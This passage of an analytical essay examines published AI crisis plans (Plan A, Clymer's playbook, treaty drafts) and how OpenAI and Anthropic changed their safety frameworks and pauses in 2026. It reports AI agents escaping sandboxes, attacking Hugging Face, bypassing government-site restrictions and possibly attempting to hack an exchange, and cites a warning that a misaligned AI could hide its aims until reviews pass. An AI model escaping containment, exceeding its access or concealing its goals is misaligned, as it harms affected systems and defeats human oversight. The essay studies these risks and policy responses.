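A new Pandemic Preparedness Strategy replaced Britain's old influenza strategy in March 2026, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's web page *Responding to a UK flu pandemic* (2011), which now marks the old one as withdrawn. Ministers had stopped following it six years earlier.

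## Published plans for an AI crisis

Britain prepared for one disease and then faced a different one. AI crisis planners have a harder version of this problem, because the crisis could be a cyberattack, mass unemployment, the loss of control over an AI system or something nobody has thought of. They differ a good deal in how much they decide in advance.

### Plan A

The most detailed published plan is *AI 2040*, released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo leads. The project's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. The new scenario, Plan A, is a recommendation. It describes year by year how the United States and China could delay *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people at almost everything, until 2040. Without a deal, *AI 2040* predicts superintelligence in about 2030.

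The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. They also trace existing chips and move them to data centers that each side can inspect. The authors think the governments could find 98.5 percent of these chips. From the early 2030s, both countries raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s, they pause at about the level of the best human experts and use AIs of that level to work on *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the aims people intend. Once the countries are very confident of success, perhaps around 2040, they give AIs the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons.

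The plan fixes a great deal in advance, but parts of it are conditional. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that he expects several halts to reassess, and perhaps to restart training with a different design. The pause can continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment. He also wants progress to be reversible. If the deal collapses, governments would destroy the data centers built under it so nobody could use the extra computing power to race ahead. According to *total research transparency would be nice*, the plan could also start with a crude stopgap deal that governments would gradually improve.

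The deal would allow an indefinite pause, but it might not last. The project's modeling gives it about a 50 percent chance of collapsing or seriously degrading before 2040. If the deal began in 2029 and the risk were the same every year, that would be about 6 percent a year, and the deal would have only a one in four chance of lasting until 2051. Alexander points to the nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia, which lasted for decades but have now expired, and to the nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely lasted two years. The authors therefore worry more that people will abandon the deal than that they will keep to it for too long, which gives them a reason to hurry.

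Plan A also comes with alternatives. In Plan B the United States sabotages Chinese AI projects to gain time, in Plan C it spends its lead on safety, and in Plan D it simply races. Plan S shuts AI development down. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who doubts that Plan A would work but thinks it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S. The authors describe Plan S only briefly, though, while Plan A has more than a dozen supplements. A president who decided in 2034 that Soares was right would find much less preparation for the switch than for carrying on. (A full draft treaty for something close to Plan S does exist, but other people wrote it.)

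The plan is also vague about who would decide on a change. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* objects that the plan explains in detail how the two countries would monitor and, if necessary, destroy each other's computers, but says almost nothing about how they would agree on which research to allow. In one episode, a training method becomes illegal because most nations, weighted by their bargaining power, consider it unsafe. One of Plan A's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to impose, had chosen to let governments handle disputes case by case, and would welcome a better procedure. This leaves governments a lot of flexibility, but a country that discovered contrary evidence would not know what it had to prove or to whom.

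### A playbook and a checklist

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer wrote a playbook for an imaginary AI company called Magma, whose only aim is to reduce the risk of a takeover by AI systems or by people using them. Clymer sees three main outcomes for Magma. It could build AI researchers trustworthy enough to take over from its human ones, or it could join a long coordinated pause. If it can do neither, it could slow down alone and let its competitors overtake it, which he calls self-destruction.

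Until one of these is in reach, Magma follows rules of thumb. It develops AI about as fast as it can until AI has made its software research roughly three times faster, giving up less than about 5 percent of its speed for safety. It spends most of its safety budget on preparations that take a long time, such as security good enough to stop a foreign government from stealing its models. After the speedup, it has to choose which ending to aim for. Clymer finds it difficult to give rules for this choice and calls the figure of three fairly arbitrary. He also says nobody can follow the playbook exactly, because the players must respond to new information.

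The playbook therefore commits Magma firmly to moving fast but only loosely to slowing down. Clymer's reason is that slowing down early would reduce Magma's influence and add little safety. But his threshold, like Nivelle's 48-hour limit, only sets the point at which to reconsider. By then, a company that has raced to the front will have investors, customers and employees who want to keep going. A company that intends to use the playbook should decide beforehand who will carry out the review and what evidence would make it slow down.

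A memo written in early 2026 for people in AI policy describes the crisis more concretely. It tells them to expect a "February 2020" moment, when AI suddenly becomes the most important political issue and policymakers have no time to think. It recommends that every AI organization keep a *runbook*, a list of specific tasks it could start at once, for each of the one to three crises it considers most likely. The organization should update the runbook twice a year and work backward from it to decide what to do now, such as getting to know the staff of congressional committees. The author expects many of the guesses to be wrong but thinks an imperfect plan is better than none, and admits to not having finished one.

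The memo's schedule of two updates a year is the clearest rule for revision in any of these plans. It gives less guidance on when to drop a runbook after a crisis has started, and even knowing when to open one may be hard. The author suspects that people will start too late, because anyone who acts on a false alarm will lose credibility. The memo became public after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some responders had found the memo's method useful, but readers disagreed about whether the crisis it plans for had already come.

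### Treaties ready to sign

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) at Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that the United States and China are unlikely to accept binding limits on AI until a crisis makes inaction too damaging, so someone should draft the agreement before then. Their precedent is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down a group of gases under the treaty that protects the ozone layer. A full American-led draft existed for years before enough countries were willing to adopt it.

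Each draft treaty would have a fixed core that sets out its scope, its main obligations and how countries would carry them out. The rest would be modules that governments could combine to suit the crisis, with a procedure for later amendments. Crossing an agreed red line would trigger a specific response. For example, if someone used AI to design a biological weapon, countries would have to start reporting threats to one another. National governments would also have emergency powers with defined triggers, subject to democratic control.

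This design makes change easier than Plan A does, partly because it settles less. The drafters would put off the most contentious questions, including enforcement and who pays, until countries were ready to bring the treaty into force. That makes a draft easier to agree on, but it leaves the hardest bargaining for the middle of a crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues also think China cannot accept outside access to its companies' models and training methods. If they are right, a useful draft must include a version that works without such access, and Plan A may be impossible.

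Kigali is a favorable example because governments eventually used the draft. Judging how well ready-made treaties work would also require counting the ones that nobody signed, and any that governments adopted in a hurry even though they did not fit the problem.

Triggers could also help people who disagree about AI reach an agreement. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggests agreeing now to take a slowdown more seriously if certain things happen, such as a super-pandemic or unemployment above 25 percent. Both sides could accept this, since skeptics expect none of these things to happen and worried people expect that some will. Mowshowitz likes the idea but asks who would make the agreement and who would keep it, since people have already disregarded several things they once considered obvious warning signs. French ministers had the same trouble enforcing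 their 48-hour limit in April 1917.

A figure like 25 percent is at least hard to reinterpret, but the most feared AI crises offer no evidence that definite. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* points out that nuclear deterrence relies on radar stations that can detect a launch, whereas the evidence that a rival was about to build superintelligence might be the judgment of experts who notoriously disagree.

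### Building capacity first

Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, would decide much less in advance. They argue that governments that act too early risk "locking in poorly designed rules", while those that wait may be too late because a competent regulator takes years to build. They would build the regulator now and leave most of the rules for later. They recommend reporting requirements, protection for whistleblowers, the capacity to test models before release, and legal definitions that officials can update without a new statute. The main cost would be public money.

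This resembles the flexible capabilities that Wormald wanted after Covid-19. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* also considers which "no regret" investments would be worth making whether or not a particular risk appears, but it concludes that the plans needed in a crisis must exist long before the crisis begins.

A government can have the capacity to respond to a crisis without knowing when to act. Britain had drafted emergency legislation before Covid-19 and still locked down late. A government with an excellent AI regulator and broad powers could hesitate in the same way if nobody had specified what information should prompt it to use them.

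*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) combines the two approaches for a single project to build very advanced AI. The project would keep the ability to turn back and set risk thresholds at which work must halt. Before each new stage, its staff would have to present a safety case, an evidence-based argument that going ahead is safe. The people who want to continue would therefore bear the burden of proof, which on the Somme fell on anyone who wanted to stop.

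### Ngo's criticism and Mowshowitz's answer

The AI Futures Project paid the AI researcher Richard Ngo to criticize drafts of Plan A, and he still had objections when it was finished. He calls it an optimistic forecast, which leaves readers unsure which events the authors want and which they included for realism. His main example is the handover. In the scenario, alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AIs in 2039, and AIs take over in 2040. Ngo thinks this is far too abrupt for most people to understand or consent to. He advised the authors to remove every date after the deal, because the pace after that should depend on things nobody can predict, such as progress on alignment or how citizens vote. He fears that, with 2040 in the title, many people will hear only that the authors want to give power to AIs by that year.

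Mowshowitz answers that people would have complained if the scenario had given no dates, and that those who stop at the headline would not have read the rest anyway. He would also like a slower handover, and says the authors would too.

Mowshowitz is probably right that dates help in writing a scenario, because they force writers to check whether one event could follow another in the time available. But a government that adopted the plan would do better to follow Ngo and replace the dates with conditions, because people may keep to a date after the reasons for it no longer apply. Once the Somme attack had a date, Haig's condition about destroying the obstacles no longer held it back.

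Ngo also thinks that Plan A too readily assumes a race between the United States and China, and that this assumption could help cause one. He expects AI to cause enough political trouble inside both countries to make their leaders cautious, and he would rather build an international deal on existing domestic rules. He compares the plan's thinking to that of the mathematician John von Neumann, who favored a preemptive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union because he reasoned too abstractly about what rivals must do. Mowshowitz also dislikes talk of a race, but he says people in Washington think in those terms and would dismiss any scenario that ignored the mistrust between the two countries.

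Kokotajlo seems to have moved toward Ngo on this question. According to Rodriguez and Cox, by late July he thought the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match its rules. Domestic rules would also be easier to amend than a treaty with a rival.

### The argument that plans cause lock-in

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, raises the lock-in worry most directly. He thinks Plan A is a step-by-step guide that "bakes in too much" and leaves little space for trial and error, though he does not object to strategies that leave a government room to maneuver. He adds that the detail in a scenario can make it seem more coherent than it is. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says that the plan is extremely iterative, since it gives people ten more years to experiment and lets outsiders see the results. A reader replied that forcing companies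 to publish their research is a very large change to make at the start, so Krier could fairly say that the plan bakes in too much. Plan A does keep many later choices open, but it has to make a few enormous ones early to do so.

Nobody seems to have tested whether a detailed AI crisis plan makes its users slower to respond to contrary evidence. Researchers could run a crisis exercise in which some teams receive a detailed plan and others a page of principles, and then change the crisis halfway through. Until someone runs such a test, the lock-in argument is an inference from wars, a pandemic and laboratory studies. It relies on several mechanisms, some with much better evidence than others.

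Reputation is one reason people stay committed to a plan. Nivelle staked his command on a breakthrough, and Dorison and colleagues found that observers put more trust in people who persist, which gives planners a reason to defend their plans. But Staw's finding that people escalate to justify their own choices has replicated poorly, and Plan A's authors have been fairly willing to revise. They asked Ngo to publish his criticism alongside the launch. Lawfare reports that Kokotajlo soon changed his estimate of how likely governments are to adopt the plan, and one author has said that it would still work with weaker transparency rules. They were more defensive with Krier. One reader counted 16 passages from his essay that they had listed as misrepresentations, and thought some looked like ordinary disagreements. An author rechecked the list and stood by all of it. All of this happened in online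 debate, where people risk little by changing their minds.

Staff and money are a bigger concern, though mostly not because of sunk costs. The students with the radar plane wanted to finish it because they had already paid for most of it, but the German army discarded four months of planning in 1940. The first equipment for inspecting data centers under Plan A would cost less than $10 billion, and much of it would also be useful for a shutdown or a looser treaty, so buying it would not commit anyone to Plan A.

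The citizen's dividend could make the plan much harder to abandon. In the scenario, the American government makes regular payments to everyone as AI takes over their work. Alexander says the payment is pegged to computing power and rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. By 2036 or 2037, only 8 percent of Americans have jobs. A president who then wanted to close the data centers, or to carry out the threat to destroy the new ones, would be taking away most voters' income. This switching cost would grow with every year that the plan succeeded.

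Other countries would rely on the deal too, as France relied on Haig. Plan A deliberately penalizes leaving, and a country that quits should expect to lose its newest data centers. This deters cheating, but it also punishes a country that leaves because it finds the deal is increasing the danger. The history of arms control suggests that such agreements are more likely to end too early than too late. An amendment procedure like the one in the Chatham House drafts would help with both problems, since members could change a promise without breaking it, much as Haig and Joffre moved the date of their attack twice and remained allies.

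A fast crisis might leave nobody time to reconsider, much as slow orders limited Rawlinson's choices just before the Somme. But British ministers changed course quickly in March 2020 once the evidence was clear, and the army analysts who misread their updates had not invested weeks in a plan. If Johnson and Tierney are right that people weigh options more fairly before they commit, a shortage of time is a reason to reconsider early, during planning.

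Plan A's first principle is to buy time, but more time helps only if contrary evidence turns up and people believe it. Kokotajlo warns that a capable AI with the wrong aims might realize that they aren't the intended ones and hide this until it no longer needed to. The plan could then pass every review and still be failing. The plan's appendix on failure describes a case in which the monitoring works but regulators defer to the companies, or officials approve a weak safety case because they want to have succeeded. Montgomery's staff similarly discounted the reports from Arnhem.

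The last mechanism is that people tend to use whatever plan is ready, and the people behind Plan A are counting on this. Alexander cites the economist Milton Friedman, who said that real political change happens only in a crisis and favors whoever has a plausible plan prepared. The best experimental support comes from Masicampo's volunteers, who missed the answer on Wikipedia because they had planned to use IMDb. Britain's influenza strategy is another example, since officials kept its main assumption longer than its details. But a ready plan is not always used. The United States set aside its existing plan for Iraq in 2003.

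In a crisis, people may also rely on a summary of the plan instead of the plan itself. Mowshowitz expects most people never to read Plan A and to remember about five points: slow AI down, make a deal with China, monitor computing power, threaten to destroy data centers, and expect very rapid change anyway. None of these points covers when to stop or think again. The halts, the indefinite pause and the switch to Plan S are all in the parts that few people will read, so it would be better to include at least one of them in the summary.

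### What people do without a plan

People without a plan still bring preconceptions to a crisis. Mowshowitz argues that officials who lack good tools will use whatever is on hand and get worse results. The memo on runbooks gives mixed examples from past crises. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the American government enacted old proposals for intelligence reform, but it also picked Iraq as an enemy based on past history. Ben Bernanke, who ran the central bank during the 2008 financial crisis, had spent much of his career studying the Great Depression, which happened to be the right preparation.

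Krier would mostly rather muddle through, as societies usually have with new technology. He argues, with good reason, that people learn about AI by building it. If developers had paused at GPT-2, a language model from 2019, they would know far less about how to make today's systems safe. Plan A accepts this argument and therefore calls for continuing to develop AI until it is about as capable as people can control. It also says that muddling through takes time, and that the plan provides a decade for it where a race might allow a few months.

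Writing a plan can also show that it does not work. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* reports that writing up an appealing idea often revealed that it contradicted another part of the scenario, which forced a choice between the two. The German staff found faults in the same way in February 1940, with the advantage that an officer in their war games was trying to beat the plan. But finding a fault does not help if nobody corrects it, as Britain showed after Exercise Cygnus.

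A plan is easier to abandon when it includes alternatives. If Moltke had kept his eastern deployment plan, he would have had one to offer the Kaiser in August 1914. Chatham House's modules and the runbooks for several crises would help in the same way, as would Plans B to S if someone worked them out properly.

Review dates are less reliable because someone has to do the review, and British officials kept putting off even a minor update of the influenza strategy. Clymer's threshold would also be vulnerable to biased measurement. Magma would presumably measure its own research speed, and its staff would know that a threefold gain would trigger a review that might slow them down. Like the loan officers who avoided giving high-risk ratings, they would have a reason to find that the gain was just under threefold.

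## What AI companies did when events tested their safety plans

AI companies have set themselves thresholds like Clymer's since 2023. They publish them in *safety frameworks*, policies that specify which capabilities or risks trigger which precautions. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, compared these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they commonly include conditions for halting development and a procedure for updating the policy. In 2026, two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had reason to use both provisions.

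### OpenAI's first halt

On 20 July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its AI agents were attacking Hugging Face. Agents are models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that thousands of agents had broken out of their *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment for tests, and that hundreds had joined the attack.

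According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided case by case which runs could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the models it meant to release. That pause had ended by the time OpenAI announced it on 18 August, but the company's largest planned run was still on hold.

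A second warning came on 7 August, when OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model in development, had critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This evidence was preliminary, whereas the attack on Hugging Face had shown that the sandboxes could fail.

OpenAI had a written rule for the weaker warning. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" threshold, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI applied this rule to a model that might have reached the threshold, and paused the Astra work that did not meet a stricter security standard. Anyone who wanted to continue that work therefore had to show that continuing was safe.

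The two-week pause looks more improvised. OpenAI said it wanted time to bring its safeguards up to standard, and cited no rule requiring a pause after an escape. It also said it now needed an approach that went beyond the framework. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the company had always said it would act if it felt that capabilities were outstripping safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The intention was sensible, but it is not a stop rule, because nobody can check whether Altman should have reached that judgment sooner.

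OpenAI's announcement did not name the people who decided. Under the framework, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the result. The final decision therefore belongs to executives who have a lot to lose from a delay, as Montgomery did in September 1944, though in this case they accepted the delay.

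Some of the evidence against the sandboxes was probably in records that nobody was checking a month before the attack on Hugging Face. In June an OpenAI agent had bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website with Medicare statistics, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). At the time, OpenAI mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every run that used tools.

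Halting a training run is much easier than halting an infantry assault. Engineers can save a model and continue later, and the pause leaves no ally exposed. The main drawback is lost time, which is valuable in a race. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimates that the new monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) thought that investigating the attack probably used between $4 million and $15 million of computing.

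OpenAI also announced that it would rewrite the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of it dated from 2023 and that models were now approaching or reaching thresholds that had been hypothetical when it was written. OpenAI insisted that the changes were not simply a reaction to the attack. The two warnings came less than three weeks apart, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

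### The second escape

The new safeguards failed on 20 September, 33 days after OpenAI announced them. A research model that was supposed to be offline found a way to send queries to a public chatbot while working on a search task. The incident did little harm, but it was strong evidence that the August safeguards were not good enough.

Those repairs had included a stop rule. If the monitoring system detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. On 20 September the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If the rule covered this alert, that was about five times as long as it allowed.

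None of the usual explanations for keeping to a plan fits this failure. The warning was clear and reached a person almost at once, and stopping one run would have been a very small loss. Perhaps the person who acknowledged the alert thought the automatic system had already acted, in which case each safeguard made the other less reliable.

OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. The escape is a more likely trigger than bad publicity, because the halt seems to have begun before the company disclosed that its agents had misbehaved on government websites. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates the halt from 20 September. One of the company's safety leads also wrote at the time that work "remains stopped", which implies that it had stopped before the announcement. An Associated Press report, KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training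 of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, instead dates the decision to 25 September, hours after the disclosure.

Unlike Nivelle in April 1917, OpenAI did stop, but it seems to have improvised again, because the August rule covered pausing individual activities, not halting all frontier training. It did better at setting conditions for restarting, which required it to confirm that the gap was closed and to carry out further *red-teaming*, or deliberate attacks on its own system. These conditions are more definite than its statement to the press that it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

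The company also will not resume training the model that had escaped. It plans to start a new run with more work on alignment, whereas a company making the sunk-cost error would have tried to save the old model.

The halt may not have addressed every problem. Transluce, an independent research firm, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not responded to questions about this when Kahn wrote.

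### Rules written after the failures

OpenAI tightened its rules over the next two months. On 28 September, during the halt, it proposed requiring developers to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", so the proposal was more a goal than a rule. In October the company cut off live internet access during frontier training. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, attributes this change to the series of incidents.

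By November OpenAI had a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That alone would not have helped much in September, when more than two hours passed before anyone stopped the run. A more relevant change is that work now stops automatically if the monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The automatic stop failed last time, so it needs frequent testing. OpenAI has its strongest models test the containment continually.

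Each of these rules came after a failure that it might have prevented or shortened. Learning this way is reasonable when failures are small, as the September escape was, but it would be a poor way to learn about a failure that nobody can reverse.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic had the clearest stop rule in the industry and gave it up in February 2026. The rule was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, explains that the policy set capability levels and the precautions each one required. If Anthropic could not put the precautions in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment.

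Version 3.0 replaced this with a more flexible system based on published safety goals and regular risk reports, some of which outsiders review. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The new policy has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

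This is a switching-cost argument. If a careful company stops and a careless one takes the lead, everyone might be less safe. The ally in the worked example made cancelling more damaging in the same way. The argument doesn't depend on past spending, because competitors would be just as close behind if the company had got its models for free.

But a pledge to pause is most useful when competitors are racing, because that is when a company is most tempted to carry on. Anthropic also knew in 2023 that it had competitors. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defense of the change, points out that earlier versions had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Its author concedes that people could easily have thought the promise was binding. French ministers had likewise taken Nivelle's 48-hour limit as binding.

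The wording supports this defense. But if Anthropic benefited from the impression that it had bound itself, for example when recruiting staff who cared about safety, it had some responsibility to correct that impression before keeping the promise became inconvenient.

The policy has not been hard to change. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four versions in the first 29 months and five more between 24 February and 8 July 2026, though some of these were probably minor corrections. A policy that changes every few weeks can keep up with events, but employees may find it difficult to object that the company is breaking a rule that may be different next month.

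### Measuring its own speed

Anthropic has also faced the measurement problem that Clymer's imaginary company would have. Anthropic's framework includes a threshold for how much AI is speeding up AI progress, so the company has to estimate how much AI is speeding up its own work.

In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR objected that the argument in this section of Anthropic's February risk report overlooked a possible large acceleration before AI could do all of the research by itself. METR also cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like the one Anthropic had used. Anthropic planned changes to the report in response, and METR took those planned changes into account.

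Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic said AI was significantly speeding up its research, but did not yet believe the research was going twice as fast as it would without AI. METR then examined internal data and estimated on 5 November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI. It also concluded that Anthropic's August report had understated the acceleration.

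The two estimates measure different things. Anthropic compared its research with what it could have done without AI, while METR compared the models' recent progress with their earlier progress. So the August figure could have been an honest underestimate. But the error was convenient for the company, and it took an outsider with access to the data to find it.

Five days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. The threshold is met if the company either observes the speedup or expects it. Anthropic based its statement on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Counting expectations is useful in a stop rule because it lets people act before the danger arrives. Here it also let Anthropic act without agreeing with METR about how much speedup had already occurred.

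On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause applies only to releases, so it is narrower than the one Anthropic had promised in 2023. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wants to slow it down. He proposes laws that would include speed limits on AI improving itself, and describes Anthropic's own measures as first steps that it hopes to formalize over time.

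The company therefore acted before it had finished writing its new policy on the pace of development. Its October roadmap had promised the policy by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Acting early was better than waiting for the policy, but outsiders have no fixed condition for judging when the pause should end.

Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is even harder to check than Altman's intention to act when he felt that safety was falling behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The promise to stop would be more useful if Amodei described the evidence that could convince Anthropic that nobody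 can build AI safely.

### What the law requires when a framework changes

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to companies of the same size. Its sponsors agreed to bring it close to California's law, and it also requires companies to publish material changes.

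Either law still lets a company loosen its framework without permission, as long as it does so publicly. In California, the company has up to 30 days afterward to explain the change. Either of OpenAI's main pauses could have begun and ended in that time. The fines are also small for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, less than the lowest estimate of what OpenAI spent on computing to investigate a single incident.

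These laws could encourage weaker promises. Breaking a voluntary pledge used to damage a company's reputation, but breaking a published framework can now be illegal, so a cautious lawyer would advise writing a vaguer one. Eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause. It gave other reasons, and the timing may be a coincidence.

OpenAI has divided its commitments between two documents. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how OpenAI meets its legal obligations, while the *Preparedness Framework* covers its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. This division could let OpenAI set itself stricter rules without legal risk. It might also let OpenAI relax those rules without owing the public a justification, depending on how regulators treat the *Preparedness Framework*.

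Publishing safety plans has done more to make companies honest about revisions than to make revising difficult. Anthropic posts old versions of its policy, usually with a marked-up copy showing what changed. It lists no marked-up copy for version 3.0, probably because so little of the old text survived. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording and target date of each goal that the company has completed or significantly changed. For example, it shows that Anthropic gave itself until January 2027 to build a system for finding weaknesses in its safeguards, and reported finishing in October 2026.

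The risk reports have been informative too. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that he was wrong to be skeptical of them, because the August report revealed alarming facts that Anthropic did not have to disclose. Having a report to examine also allowed METR to find that it understated the acceleration.

A published justification written within 30 days would have been useful to historians of the Somme and the Compiègne meeting. But companies write these documents for the public and leave things out. In November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but readers have to trust METR's judgment.

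### Looser before a crisis, stricter after an incident

None of this looks much like lock-in. Both companies have changed their plans repeatedly, and they have done so in both directions.

OpenAI and Anthropic loosened their safety commitments when they faced real competition but the danger was still mostly hypothetical. Promising to stop is easy when the threshold is years away, but the promise becomes harder to keep as the threshold approaches. In April 2025, OpenAI said it would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. It had previously promised not to release anything above medium risk, according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic loosened its commitments ten months later for a similar reason.

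OpenAI and Anthropic both became more cautious after their own models caused trouble. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic found that its models had also broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic still said in August that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, and it paused releases only in late November. Outside pressure may explain part of the change, since by then OpenAI faced a Senate investigation and both companies faced calls to slow down.

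The 2026 pauses weaken one argument for loosening safety plans. In February, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and its most advanced training for eleven days, and it remained one of the leading developers. This shows that a company can pause briefly without losing its position, but a six-month pause would give competitors far more time to catch up.

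The public record probably makes the companies look more responsive than they are, because a company has much more reason to announce that it stopped after a warning than that it considered a warning and carried on. The Australian government did not learn of the June breach of its website until September.
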